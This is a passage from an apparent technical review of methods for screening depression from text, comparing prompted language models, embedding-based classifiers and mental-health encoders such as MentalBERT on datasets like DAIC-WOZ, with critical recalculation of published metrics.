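A yes-or-no answer is the easiest to process, but its threshold is hidden inside the model, so users can't adjust it to catch more cases. A total score can be ranked and cut off at any point, but it doesn't show which symptoms produced it. With eight separate scores, a clinician can check each one against the transcript. People rarely mention every symptom, which makes the sum less reliable. This speaker says nothing about appetite, self-worth, concentration or movement. If the model scores each of these as 1 instead of 0, the total rises from 7 to 11 and the speaker screens positive.

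The fourth form uses probabilities that the model computes anyway. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) describes the procedure, which its experiments apply to 11 open-weight models:

1. Begin the model's reply with a cue such as "Answer:".
2. Record the probability of each permitted answer as the next token, without letting the model pick one.
3. Add up variants of the same answer, such as "Yes" with and without a space before it.
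4. Divide by the total for all permitted answers, so that their probabilities sum to 1.

The total before the division shows how closely the model follows the requested format. The result is a graded score, but computing it requires access to token probabilities, which not every commercial service provides.

The same idea works for a total score. Moon and colleagues add up the probabilities of all totals at or above the cutoff:

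P(depressed) = sum of p(s) for every total s ≥ 10

For the invented passage, suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.15 to a total of 7, 0.20 to 9, 0.25 to 10, 0.30 to 12 and 0.10 to 14. The most probable total is 12, but P(depressed), the summed probability of totals of 10 or more, is 0.25 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.65. Moon and colleagues also calculate a confidence, 2 × |P − 0.5|, which here is 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. They used both formulas with a fine-tuned model, but neither depends on fine-tuning.

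### Results on interviews

Teferra and colleagues tested how well seven models could score each depression symptom from 100 DAIC-WOZ interviews. GPT-4o had the highest average accuracy. It matched the participant's exact answer, from 0 to 3, in 48.9% of cases, and in 75.9% after the team reduced each score to 0 or 1. But on that easier task, all seven models were within four percentage points of each other in accuracy, and GPT-4o had the lowest Matthews correlation, 0.25, compared with 0.35 for Cohere's model. Rare symptoms explain much of the gap between accuracy and correlation. Few participants reported slowed or restless movement, so a model can score everyone 0 on that symptom and be right nearly every time. Five of the seven models had a correlation of zero or below on it.

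Merzougui, Dias and colleagues, in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Depression Symptom Estimation*, also prompted models for eight symptom scores, but added them up and used a cutoff of 10 to classify depression. They tested the models on the 47 interviews of the DAIC-WOZ test set, 14 of them with depressed participants, and set the temperature to 0. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified 40 people correctly, for a macro-F1 of 0.84. The much smaller Mistral-7B got 39 right, and the other three models got 34 or 35. Classifying everyone as not depressed would get 33 right. None of the team's fine-tuned models exceeded a macro-F1 of 0.74. The team warns that DAIC-WOZ may have been in the prompted models' pretraining data, which would inflate their scores.

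Small models did far worse in Ling and Chorney's *Large Language Model in Automatic Depression Detection* (2026). They tested only open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters because they wanted models that a clinic could run on its own computers without sending patient data elsewhere. Each model labelled every DAIC-WOZ transcript as depressed or not ten times. DeepSeek-R1 14B had the highest accuracy, 67.7%, but labelling everyone in the full dataset as not depressed would give 70%. The one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 reached a sensitivity of 92.9%, but no model's F1 exceeded 56.4%, which means that Gemma's specificity was at most about 41%. Ling and Chorney conclude that current local models are not adequate for screening.

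That conclusion may be too broad. Ali and colleagues asked eight models yes-or-no questions about all 275 E-DAIC interviews. Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, reached a balanced accuracy of 75.0% with the best of three prompts, close to Gemini 1.5 Pro's top result of 76.2%. With another prompt, its balanced accuracy was only 67.7%. Ling and Chorney used one standard prompt, so some of their models might have done better with different wording.

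### Adding examples or reasoning steps

In few-shot prompting, the researcher places a few labelled transcripts in the prompt before the one to be judged. Chain-of-thought prompting instead asks the model to reason in writing before it answers. The written reasoning then becomes part of the text from which the model produces its answer. Merzougui and colleagues compared both with plain zero-shot prompting on the same 47 people, using macro-F1 for the yes-or-no decision:

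| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot (best number of examples, up to three) | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.62 |

Adding examples to the prompt helped one model slightly and hurt four. A likely reason is that each example is an entire interview, so three of them make the prompt about four times as long but show only a few of the ways depressed people talk. Ali and colleagues used two interviews with depressed people and one with a non-depressed person, and also found gains for some models and losses for others. They left the example interviews in the test data, which could only have raised the few-shot scores.

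Chain-of-thought prompting reduced the average error of Llama 3.1 8B's PHQ-8 totals from 4.02 points to 2.89, but more of the totals were on the wrong side of the cutoff of 10, and macro-F1 fell too. DeepSeek-R1 8B's macro-F1 didn't change, possibly because the model reasons before answering even without being told to.

### Dep-LLM and the frontier models of 2026

Other researchers split the task into separate steps. In *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model*, a prompted model extracts features linked to depression from the transcript, and a linear regression then predicts the PHQ-8 total. Its average error was 2.91 points, but the regression needs labelled cases. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dep-LLM*, built a pipeline with no training at all. It gathers evidence by theme, not by symptom:

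1. The model extracts what the participant said about family, work, mental state and medical history, and then writes an overall summary from those four extracts.
2. For each of the five themes, it estimates how far the evidence points to depression, to health or to neither, and writes a short rationale for each.
3. A program calculates how certain the model was while writing each rationale.
4. The program multiplies each estimate by a weight based on that certainty and adds up the themes. By default, it flags the person if the weighted support for depression is at least as large as the support for health.

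In step 3, the program calculates certainty from the entropy of the candidates for each token, H = −Σ p log₂ p. If two candidates are equally likely, H is 1 bit; if their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, H is 0.47 bits. Certainty is 1/H, so it is 1 in the first case and 2.1 in the second. The program averages this value over the rationale. The average measures how predictable the wording was, not whether the rationale is true.

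Lyu and colleagues compared the pipeline with a plain prompt on 21 open models, using the DAIC-WOZ test set. The pipeline raised macro-F1 for 19 of them, and the median gain across all 21 was about 0.06. Gemma 3 12B had the best result, rising from 0.685 with the plain prompt to 0.818 with the pipeline. They also tested five commercial models from 2026 without the pipeline. The counts in this table are calculated from their published accuracy and F1 values.

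| Model | Depressed people found (of 14) | False positives (of 33) | Macro-F1, DAIC-WOZ | Macro-F1, E-DAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 12 | 12 | 0.691 | 0.679 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 7 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Grok 4.3 | 10 | 9 | 0.696 | 0.626 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 9 | 0.668 | 0.725 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8 | 8 | 0.657 | 0.689 |
| Gemma 3 12B, plain prompt | 11 | 11 | 0.685 | 0.596 |
| Gemma 3 12B with Dep-LLM | 10 | 3 | 0.818 | 0.733 |

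The pipeline improved Gemma's results only by reducing false positives from 11 to 3, and Gemma missed one more depressed person with it. Some clinics may find that a good trade, but it doesn't improve detection of depression. Lyu and colleagues also chose Gemma 3 12B for the comparison with commercial models because it had scored best of the 21 models on the same 47 people, so its lead is probably inflated. On E-DAIC's 56 test interviews, Gemma classified 42 people correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro classified 41.

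Lyu and colleagues tested their pipeline by removing parts one at a time. When Gemma 3 12B judged the whole interview at once instead of theme by theme, macro-F1 fell to 0.644, below the plain prompt. Using the themes without confidence weights gave 0.704, and simple weights raised this to 0.783. Replacing the simple weights with a formula they call modulation raised it to 0.818, which amounts to two more people classified correctly. They attribute this gain to the formula amplifying reliable evidence, which is doubtful because the published formula doesn't do so consistently. For each theme, it divides the harmonic mean of all five themes' confidences by the product of the other four themes' confidences. Suppose the confidence is 2.0 for every depression rationale and 2.2 for every health rationale. The weights are then 2.0/2.0⁴ = 0.125 and 2.2/2.2⁴ = 0.094, so the depression rationales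 get a third more weight despite their lower confidence.

The frontier models' results are modest, even though these models are much stronger than their predecessors at most other tasks. Three of the five classified 33 people correctly, no more than a program that flags nobody, but they found 8 to 12 of the depressed participants. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, classified 40 correctly in Merzougui and colleagues' test on the same interviews. Those researchers asked for eight symptom scores and refined their prompts on the development interviews, so better prompts might well raise the newer models' scores. The transcripts may also contain too little information to predict the questionnaire results much more accurately.

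### Social media posts, clinical notes and doctor's visits

Recognising emotions in a post is an easier task for a prompted model, because the evidence is in the text. In *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models*, Gulino and Petrucci (2026) ran nine local models on the DepressionEmo posts. They gave each model the post and a list of eight emotions, and asked it to answer "true" or "false" for each emotion. The best model, gemma3:27b, reached a macro-F1 of 0.70 with no training. BART, an older and much smaller language model that other researchers had fine-tuned on about 4,800 of the posts, reached 0.76. The results show little effect of model size beyond the smallest model, although Gulino and Petrucci describe size as the main predictor of performance. The two-billion-parameter gemma2:2b scored 0.65, and only qwen3:0.6b did badly, at 0.35.

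They then turned the emotions into a severity index, with 3 points for suicidal intent, 2 each for hopelessness and worthlessness, and 1 for each of the others. A post with 7 or more points counts as severe, and about 43% of posts in Reddit's main depression forum met that threshold. Like the emotion labels, the index describes the post and not its author's health.

Ignashina and colleagues looked for 16 symptoms in 85 annotated clinical notes from 22 patients aged 15 to 17. They prompted FLAN-T5, a small model from Google, to classify whether each note implied a statement such as "the patient is not taking proper care of themselves". They gave Llama 3 70B and Phi-3.5-mini a direct question and three worked examples.

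| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

Llama found nearly every symptom, but two-thirds of its findings were wrong. It could also report overeating when a note mentioned sadness, and it reported sadness from a message about delayed laboratory results. The comparison doesn't show that small models are better, because the models received different prompts and different amounts of text, and some symptoms appeared in only two notes. In a second test, the team applied FLAN-T5 to the notes of 924 patients, half of them with depression, and trained ordinary classifiers on the symptoms it found. The best classifier had an AUC of 0.71 and identified 52% of the depressed patients.

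The closest test to real screening used recordings of 1,108 visits to primary care doctors, where depression was rarely the reason for the visit. Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Detection at the Point of Care*, prompted OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B to write the patient's risk of depression as a decimal between 0 and 1, which gives a graded score without using token probabilities. Its AUC against the PHQ-9 was 0.774, compared with 0.742 for the best of three trained classifiers, a difference smaller than the trained model's variation between test folds. At the threshold with the highest F1, GPT-OSS found about 187 of the 253 depressed patients and wrongly flagged about 283 others. The recordings date from 2002 to 2006, and the speech recogniser got many words wrong, so clearer audio might improve the result. When GPT-OSS was given only the patient's first 128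 tokens, its AUC was 0.675.

### Severity grades and symptoms nobody mentions

Prompted models do best when they are asked whether a symptom is present and the speaker has named it. In the adolescents' notes, FLAN-T5 had an F1 of 0.92 for sleep problems, which patients and doctors tend to mention in plain terms, but its precision for "feeling down" was 0.40.

Grading severity is much harder than making a yes-or-no decision. In Ali and colleagues' study, the best balanced accuracy on transcripts was 76.2% for yes or no and 48.8% for five grades. Guessing would give 50% and 20%, so part of the drop comes from having more options. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, Merzougui and colleagues measured a macro-F1 of 0.84 for the yes-or-no decision and 0.31 for five grades. The average error of its totals, 3.5 points, helps to explain the difference. Most PHQ-8 grades are five points wide, so an overestimate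 of three points moves someone with a true total of 7, 8 or 9 into the next grade. The yes-or-no decision changes only for people near 10, and many participants score well below that. The questionnaire also asks on how many days a symptom occurred, which people seldom say in conversation, so "I'm not sleeping well" could score 1, 2 or 3.

Merzougui and colleagues' models had the most trouble with absent and mild symptoms, and part of the difficulty is deciding how to score a symptom that the text never mentions. The prompt in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (2025) instructs the model to answer "No", with the highest possible confidence, whenever the transcript contains no evidence of a symptom. This prevents the model from inventing symptoms, as Llama did with the clinical notes. But it also treats a symptom nobody asked about as firmly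 denied, so the PHQ-8 total for a depressed person who never mentions appetite or concentration can be up to six points too low.

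## Text embeddings with a trained classifier

A classifier trained on embeddings can learn from labelled cases how texts relate to labels in a particular dataset, whereas a researcher using a prompted model can change only the prompt. The classifier gives each person a probability and takes very little compute to run.

### From text to probability

Wiebel, Eijsbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses*, used a typical pipeline. They asked 812 people online about their mental health, suicidal thoughts, medical history and depression, and processed the four answers like this:

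1. A pretrained model called mxbai-embed-large-v1 converts each token of an answer into 1,024 numbers.
2. The program averages these numbers over all the tokens, so a short answer and a long one both become one list of 1,024.
3. It joins the lists for the four answers into a single list of 4,096 numbers.
4. A regression trained on labelled participants turns that list into a prediction.

Only the last step involves training on labels. The individual numbers in the list can't be interpreted, but texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Wiebel and colleagues also put the question in front of each answer before embedding it, because an answer such as "no, never" is ambiguous on its own. Their predictions improved.

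They were predicting a rating from 1 to 5. For a yes-or-no label, the simplest classifier is logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x₁ to xₙ are the numbers in the embedding, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, and b is a constant. Suppose embeddings have only three dimensions and training produced the weights 2, 1 and −1 and a constant of 0.2.

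| Person (invented) | Embedding | z | Probability of depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, −0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 + 1.2 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.8 | 0.69 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.1, 0.3) | 0.2 − 1.0 + 0.1 − 0.3 = −1.0 | 0.27 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags A and not B. The training program finds the weights by minimising a total penalty, which is the sum of −ln(p) for each depressed person and −ln(1 − p) for everyone else. If A is depressed, the probability of 0.69 adds 0.37 to the penalty. If not, it adds 1.17, and the program shifts the weights to reduce such errors.

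Boosted trees, the other common choice, replace the weighted sum with many small decision trees. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests to single dimensions, such as whether dimension 1 is above 0.2, and adds or subtracts a small amount depending on the results. The training program fits the first tree to the labels and each later tree to the remaining errors, often for hundreds of trees. If three trees give a person +0.5, +0.3 and −0.2, their sum, z, is 0.6, and the same formula as before gives a probability of 0.65. Unlike plain logistic regression, boosted trees can learn that a high value on one dimension matters only when another is low. XGBoost is a widely used program for training them.

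### Few labels, many dimensions

Labelled text from a few hundred people can be enough for training because the embedding model has already learned the language from other text. Gu, Kjell and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry*, measured how the gains shrink as the training sample grows. They asked 963 people online whether they had been depressed over the last two weeks, and embedded the answers with RoBERTa-large, an encoder similar to BERT. Predictions from one written paragraph correlated with PHQ-9 totals at r = 0.69. They then retrained their models, which covered several answer formats and questionnaires, on smaller groups. The correlations were within 0.24 of the full-sample values with 100 people, within 0.09 with 300, and within 0.05 with 500.

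Fine-tuning the encoder means fitting far more parameters to the same labels than training a classifier on its embeddings. In *Empirical Evaluation of Pre-trained Transformers for Human-Level NLP*, Ganesan, Matero and colleagues (2021) updated only the top two layers of RoBERTa, which still meant tens of millions of parameters. Trained on 500 Facebook users, the fine-tuned model predicted gender with an F1 of 0.60, while a simple classifier on unchanged embeddings reached 0.74. For age, the two were almost equal. The team did not test this on depression, and fine-tuning methods have improved since.

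Even a simple classifier can overfit, learning chance patterns in the training data that don't recur in new people. The risk is high when the embedding has more dimensions than there are people. Suppose person A's embedding is (1, 0) and person B's is (0, 1). The weights (5, −5) classify A as depressed and B as healthy, (−5, 5) does the reverse, (5, 5) flags both and (−5, −5) flags neither. Every possible labelling has a set of weights that fits it, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the classifier has learned anything about depression. The same is almost always true of 850 people whose embeddings have 3,072 dimensions. If a researcher labelled those people by tossing a coin, logistic regression could still fit every label, but it would do no better than chance on new people.

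One remedy is ridge regression, which penalises large weights and which both Gu and Wiebel used. Another is to reduce the number of dimensions. Principal components analysis replaces the original numbers with a smaller set of weighted combinations that preserve most of the variation between texts, and it needs no labels. Ganesan and colleagues tested this on two mental health tasks, predicting children's behaviour scores and suicide risk on Reddit. Reducing the 768 dimensions to about 45 was enough to match the best result with 200 training cases, and 64 were enough with 500. Neither task was predicting depression, so these numbers are only a rough guide for it. The regression in *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model* avoids the problem by using only 23 features, taken from a prompted model, for 140 training participants.

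What people write about matters at least as much as the classifier. Wiebel and colleagues trained their model on 600 people and tested it on the other 212. Its predictions correlated at r = 0.77 with the PHQ-9 and at 0.82 with psychotherapists' averaged ratings of how much support each person needed. These correlations are very high, but the participants had answered direct questions about their mental health, and the therapists had read the same answers along with the questionnaire scores. Wiebel and colleagues also note that 0.82 is higher than the correlation between two individual therapists, 0.78. But averaging ratings reduces noise, and the model's correlations with those two therapists separately were only 0.77 and 0.73.

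Results are very different when the text has little bearing on the person's current mood. *No Transformer Beats Six Covariates* (Kua, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) used essays that British children wrote at age 11 about their future lives to predict depressive symptoms at 23. Six facts about the child, including sex, father's social class and teachers' ratings of behaviour, gave an AUC of 0.737. Adding a score from BERT embeddings changed the AUC by 0.0003, and adding one from a newer embedding model lowered it by 0.0013. This is long-range prediction, not screening, but it would be useful for screening studies to compare embeddings with basic facts about the person too.

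### Prompts and embeddings on Korean sentence completions

Lho, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide*, tried both methods on 1,064 psychiatric patients aged 18 to 39 at a hospital in Seoul. The patients had completed 50 unfinished sentences as part of a psychological assessment. The team joined each patient's answers into four texts, on self-concept, family, gender and relationships with other people. They counted patients as depressed if they scored at or above the cutoff for moderate depression on either the Beck inventory or the Zung scale, another self-report form, and 810 patients (76%) did. The other 254 were also psychiatric patients, and many of them probably had other disorders or milder depression.

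The team told GPT-4o that it was an experienced psychiatrist and asked for a 1 (high risk of depression) or a 0 (lower risk). For the few-shot version, they added two examples of each kind. They also embedded the texts with three OpenAI models, trained four types of classifier on the embeddings from 80% of the patients, and tested them on the rest. All the methods worked best on the self-concept text, which covers patients' views of their abilities, guilt, past and future. On that text, GPT-4o had an AUC of 0.720 zero-shot and 0.754 few-shot. XGBoost had an AUC of 0.841 when trained on the 3,072-dimensional embeddings from text-embedding-3-large. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, a systematic review from October 2026, repeats the three numbers as a straightforward ranking.

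The ranking is misleading because the two AUCs come from different kinds of output. XGBoost's AUC comes from graded probabilities, but GPT-4o gave only yes-or-no answers, and Muschelli proved that the AUC of such answers equals their balanced accuracy. Lho and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o's AUC matched its balanced accuracy, but they took this as a sign that the uneven class sizes had done little harm.

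Accuracy and macro-F1 give a fairer comparison, since both are calculated from each method's yes-or-no decisions. Zero-shot GPT-4o had an accuracy of 0.814 and a macro-F1 of 0.730, almost the same as XGBoost's 0.822 and 0.737. Flagging every patient would give an accuracy of 0.761, because 76% were depressed.

Lho and colleagues do not give sensitivity and specificity in their main results, but both can be calculated from the published figures. For zero-shot GPT-4o, the AUC gives the sum of the two:

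sensitivity + specificity = 2 × 0.720 = 1.440

Accuracy weights them by the share of patients in each group:

0.761 × sensitivity + 0.239 × specificity = 0.814

The calculation gives GPT-4o a sensitivity of about 0.90 and a specificity of about 0.54, which means it correctly flagged roughly 729 of the 810 depressed patients and wrongly flagged 117 of the other 254. These counts match the published macro-F1 of 0.730, so the calculation is probably close. Based on its accuracy and macro-F1, XGBoost correctly flagged 148 of about 162 depressed test patients and wrongly flagged 24 of about 51 others.

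| Method | Published AUC | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Sensitivity (calculated) | Specificity (calculated) | Balanced accuracy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 0.720 | 0.814 | 0.730 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o, few-shot | 0.754 | 0.745 | 0.702 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| XGBoost on embeddings | 0.841 | 0.822 | 0.737 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Flagging everyone | 0.500 | 0.761 | 0.432 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

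At the threshold the team used, XGBoost therefore made nearly the same trade-off between missed cases and false alarms as zero-shot GPT-4o. Adding few-shot examples raised GPT-4o's AUC, but it also led the model to flag fewer patients. It missed about 130 more patients with depression and wrongly flagged about 60 fewer patients without depression, so its accuracy fell below that of flagging everyone.

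XGBoost's graded scores are still an advantage, because a clinic could move the threshold to suit its needs. How much this would improve decisions depends on how the scores are distributed. If the scores of depressed and non-depressed patients followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.841 would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.76 at the best threshold. Few-shot GPT-4o reached 0.754 with no threshold to choose.

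Three further details make XGBoost's lead, with an AUC of 0.841, less secure. Lho and colleagues scored GPT-4o on all 1,064 patients but XGBoost on only about 213, and XGBoost's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.783 to 0.897. Its AUC was also the highest of twelve combinations of embedding and classifier on those test patients, so some of its lead may be luck. With the same embeddings, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.758 and a support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between the two classes, had 0.736. On the second task, detecting a high risk of suicide, XGBoost's AUC was 0.724 and zero-shot GPT-4o's was 0.731, even though XGBoost had the advantage of graded scores. When Moon and colleagues obtained graded answers from GPT-4.5 on their Korean memory narratives, its AUC was 0.749, close to the 0.762 of an embedding classifier.

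The choice of embedding made a large difference in Lho and colleagues' test. All four classifiers did better with the 3,072-dimensional embedding than with either of OpenAI's 1,536-dimensional ones, so the extra dimensions evidently carried enough useful information to outweigh the added risk of overfitting. A classifier can have a respectable AUC and still make poor decisions. For example, XGBoost on the oldest embedding, text-embedding-002-ada, had an AUC of 0.755, but its accuracy of 0.756 was slightly worse than flagging everyone would have achieved.

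Some depressed patients may be hard for either method to detect. Reading individual cases, the team found that GPT-4o had missed one patient who was trying to present a positive self-image and another who had given superficial answers. They also suggest that pretraining on mental health text may be unnecessary because general models did well, but they did not test any model pretrained that way.

### Embedding a summary of the post

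Researchers can also combine the two methods by having a generative model rewrite the text before it is embedded. Kim, Imieye and Yin (2025), in *Interpretable Depression Detection from Social Media Text Using LLM-Derived Embeddings*, asked a model to describe the mental state of a post's author in one or two sentences and trained classifiers on embeddings of these descriptions. A 2026 revision of the paper uses GPT-5.5 to write them. The description is meant to remove irrelevant detail and spell out what the post only implies, and a clinician can also read it.

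Kim and colleagues compared this with embedding the original posts, using the same 768-dimensional embedding model, and with asking GPT-5.5 for the label directly. The first task was to separate depressive from non-depressive posts, and the second was to distinguish between depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The random forest in the table combines the votes of 100 decision trees.

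| Classifier | Depressive or not: accuracy, post | Depressive or not: accuracy, summary | Three conditions: macro-F1, post | Three conditions: macro-F1, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.838 | 0.886 | 0.765 | 0.776 |
| Support vector machine | 0.862 | 0.861 | 0.770 | 0.819 |
| Random forest | 0.854 | 0.878 | 0.730 | 0.744 |

Summaries helped in five of the six comparisons, but GPT-5.5 did better than every classifier when it answered the question directly. Its accuracy, precision, recall and F1 on the first task were all about 0.97 or 0.98, and its macro-F1 on the three conditions was 0.876. Even the older GPT-4o reached 0.855. The classifiers probably did worse because the summaries, for which GPT-5.5 was asked to give "any signs of mental health conditions", often contain its own verdict, and the embedding and classifier can only lose information from that verdict.

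On the first task, the summaries also did worse than counts from psychological word lists, a much older method. When Kim and colleagues added these counts to the embedding of the original post, the random forest scored about 0.90 or higher on all four measures, ahead of every classifier that used summaries. Their explanation that summaries make hidden signs of depression more accessible doesn't account for this result.

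The first task is also easier than its name suggests. All the non-depressive posts came from two Reddit forums where people ask whether they behaved badly or confess to embarrassing mistakes, while the depressive posts came from five mental health datasets. Each class has 50,480 posts, and the depressive class reaches that total only if it includes every post in the five datasets, even the thousands labelled as anxiety, PTSD or minimal depression. A classifier could therefore do well by recognising which collection a post came from. The non-depressive posts were also longer, averaging 341 and 386 words in the two forums, compared with 95 to 253 in the mental health datasets.

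Trained classifiers did best on the third task, sorting 33,498 posts into four levels of severity. Logistic regression on the summaries had the highest accuracy, 58%, slightly ahead of the classifiers that used the original posts and well ahead of the zero-shot models. Always choosing the largest class would give 27%. Labels are probably most useful here because the boundary between "mild" and "moderate" is a convention of the dataset. A classifier can learn that boundary from thousands of labeled examples, which a zero-shot model doesn't get.

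A clinician can read the summary, but it doesn't fully explain the prediction, because the classifier works on 768 numbers derived from the summary, and these don't show which phrase led to the decision. A prompted model can also supply a number instead of a summary. For example, Ishikawa and Duke's hybrid model for E-DAIC combines a trained text model with a depression probability from a prompted one.

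## MentalBERT, MentalRoBERTa and other encoders trained on mental-health text

Training a classifier on embeddings leaves the encoder unchanged. Researchers can instead continue training the encoder on text about mental health before using any labels. Lho and colleagues did not test this, but several other teams have, mostly with MentalBERT and MentalRoBERTa, two free encoders released in 2021.

### From hidden words to a depression classifier

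In BERT's pretraining, a program hides some of the tokens in a passage, usually 15%, and the model estimates the probability of every word in its vocabulary for each gap. Suppose the hidden word in this invented sentence is "meds":

> "I came off my ____ in March and the crying started again."

"Bike" would also fit the words before the gap, but the words after it make a medicine more likely. If BERT gives "meds" a probability of 0.05, the penalty is −ln(0.05) = 3.0, and the program adjusts the model's weights to reduce it. Nobody has to label the text, because the hidden word is the right answer.

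Continued pretraining repeats this training on text from one field. After millions of forum sentences, the model might give "meds" a probability of 0.40, which lowers the penalty to 0.9. By then it has learned how people on these forums write about medication, but not which of them are depressed.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built MentalBERT from BERT-base, which has 110 million weights, and MentalRoBERTa from RoBERTa-base, a later encoder of the same design trained on more text. They continued training both models on 13.7 million sentences from posts on seven Reddit forums, including r/depression, r/SuicideWatch, r/Anxiety and r/bipolar. Training ran for 624,000 steps of 64 text sequences each and took about eight days on four graphics processors.

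MentalBERT is a model for predicting hidden words in text, according to the Hugging Face page where researchers download it. Given a post, it returns either predicted words or a list of numbers representing the post, but no depression score. A classification layer added to the model starts with random weights, so it has to be trained before it can screen for depression. The page describes the model's purpose as "non-clinical use" and warns that its predictions are not diagnoses. Users have to log in before downloading it because some of the predicted words are disturbing.

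Turning the encoder into a screen takes labelled cases and a second round of training:

1. The encoder reads a text with a special token placed in front of it. The 768 numbers that the last layer computes for this token represent the whole text.
2. A small neural network converts those numbers into a probability for each class.
3. The program compares the probabilities with the reference labels and adjusts the weights of both the small network and the encoder.

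The last step separates fine-tuning from the embedding method. Ji and colleagues kept the adjustments to the encoder very small, using a learning rate one third of that for the new layers, so that the encoder would keep most of what it had learned in pretraining.

### The original results, task by task

Ji and colleagues fine-tuned MentalBERT, MentalRoBERTa and the general models they came from on eight datasets. The F1 scores below, in percent, are from the 2022 conference version of *MentalBERT*.

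| Task and dataset | BERT | MentalBERT | Change | RoBERTa | MentalRoBERTa | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, Reddit users (eRisk) | 88.54 | 86.20 | −2.34 | 92.25 | 93.38 | +1.13 |
| Depression, Twitter users (CLPsych) | 62.75 | 62.63 | −0.12 | 66.07 | 69.71 | +3.64 |
| Depression, Reddit posts (Depression_Reddit) | 90.90 | 94.62 | +3.72 | 95.11 | 94.23 | −0.88 |
| Suicide risk, Reddit (UMD) | 58.01 | 58.26 | +0.25 | 60.26 | 58.58 | −1.68 |
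| Suicidal ideation, Twitter (T-SID) | 88.51 | 88.61 | +0.10 | 88.76 | 89.01 | +0.25 |
| Several conditions, Reddit (SWMH) | 70.46 | 71.11 | +0.65 | 72.03 | 72.16 | +0.13 |
| Causes of stress, short messages (SAD) | 62.72 | 67.34 | +4.62 | 67.53 | 68.44 | +0.91 |
| Stress, Reddit (Dreaddit) | 78.26 | 80.04 | +1.78 | 80.56 | 81.76 | +1.20 |
| Average | 75.02 | 76.10 | +1.08 | 77.82 | 78.41 | +0.59 |

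Continued pretraining on mental-health text raised average scores by about one point for BERT and half a point for RoBERTa, and Ji and colleagues conclude that it improves performance. However, MentalBERT beat BERT on only one of the three depression tasks, and plain RoBERTa scored higher than MentalBERT on all eight tasks. Switching from BERT to RoBERTa raised the average score by 2.8 points, more than twice the gain from training BERT on mental-health forums.

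Some of these differences are only a few cases. The published recall figures appear to be averages weighted by class size, which equal accuracy, so they can be converted into counts. MentalRoBERTa classified 211 of the 300 CLPsych test users correctly, and RoBERTa 203. On eRisk the lead was 7 out of 619. Ji and colleagues report one score per model and task, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training. They also took their pretraining text from the same kind of Reddit forums as several of the test sets, and they do not describe removing test posts from it.

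### Repeated runs and other kinds of text

Fine-tuning results vary by chance, because the new layers start from random weights and the program shuffles the training texts. Kua and colleagues measured this variation when they used childhood essays to predict symptoms at 23. In their first run, MentalBERT had an AUC of 0.619 and BERT 0.669. Over five runs with a slower training schedule, MentalBERT averaged 0.671 and BERT 0.663. BERT ranked first among seven encoders in three of the five runs and last in one. After correction for multiple tests, none of the five encoders with domain pretraining was detectably better than its general counterpart.

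Children's essays from 1969 have little in common with Reddit posts, so they are a hard test for MentalBERT. Tweets about stress are closer to its training text. In *StressRoBERTa*, Alqahtani, Kayi and Diab (2025) fine-tuned several encoders to recognise people who report chronic stress. RoBERTa, MentalBERT and MentalRoBERTa all had an F1 of 81%, BERT had 80%, and the team's own encoder, StressRoBERTa, had 82%. StressRoBERTa's pretraining text came only from Reddit users who had reported a diagnosis of depression, anxiety or PTSD, and the team credits this narrower selection for the extra point. One point on 839 test tweets is too small a difference to support that explanation, and on Dreaddit StressRoBERTa and plain RoBERTa both scored 81%. Alqahtani and colleagues call for significance tests over several runs.

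Pretraining on text from the wrong field can make a model worse. ClinicalBERT, trained on hospital notes, scored 75% on the stress tweets, five points below BERT, and trailed BERT by 13 points in Ji and colleagues' eRisk test. Patients don't write the way doctors write notes about them. MentalBERT may have a similar problem with spoken interviews, diaries and other text that doesn't read like an English-language forum, and accuracy often drops when a model moves to a new platform. For other languages, researchers have to start from a different encoder, as *MentalMARBERT* (2026) does for Arabic.

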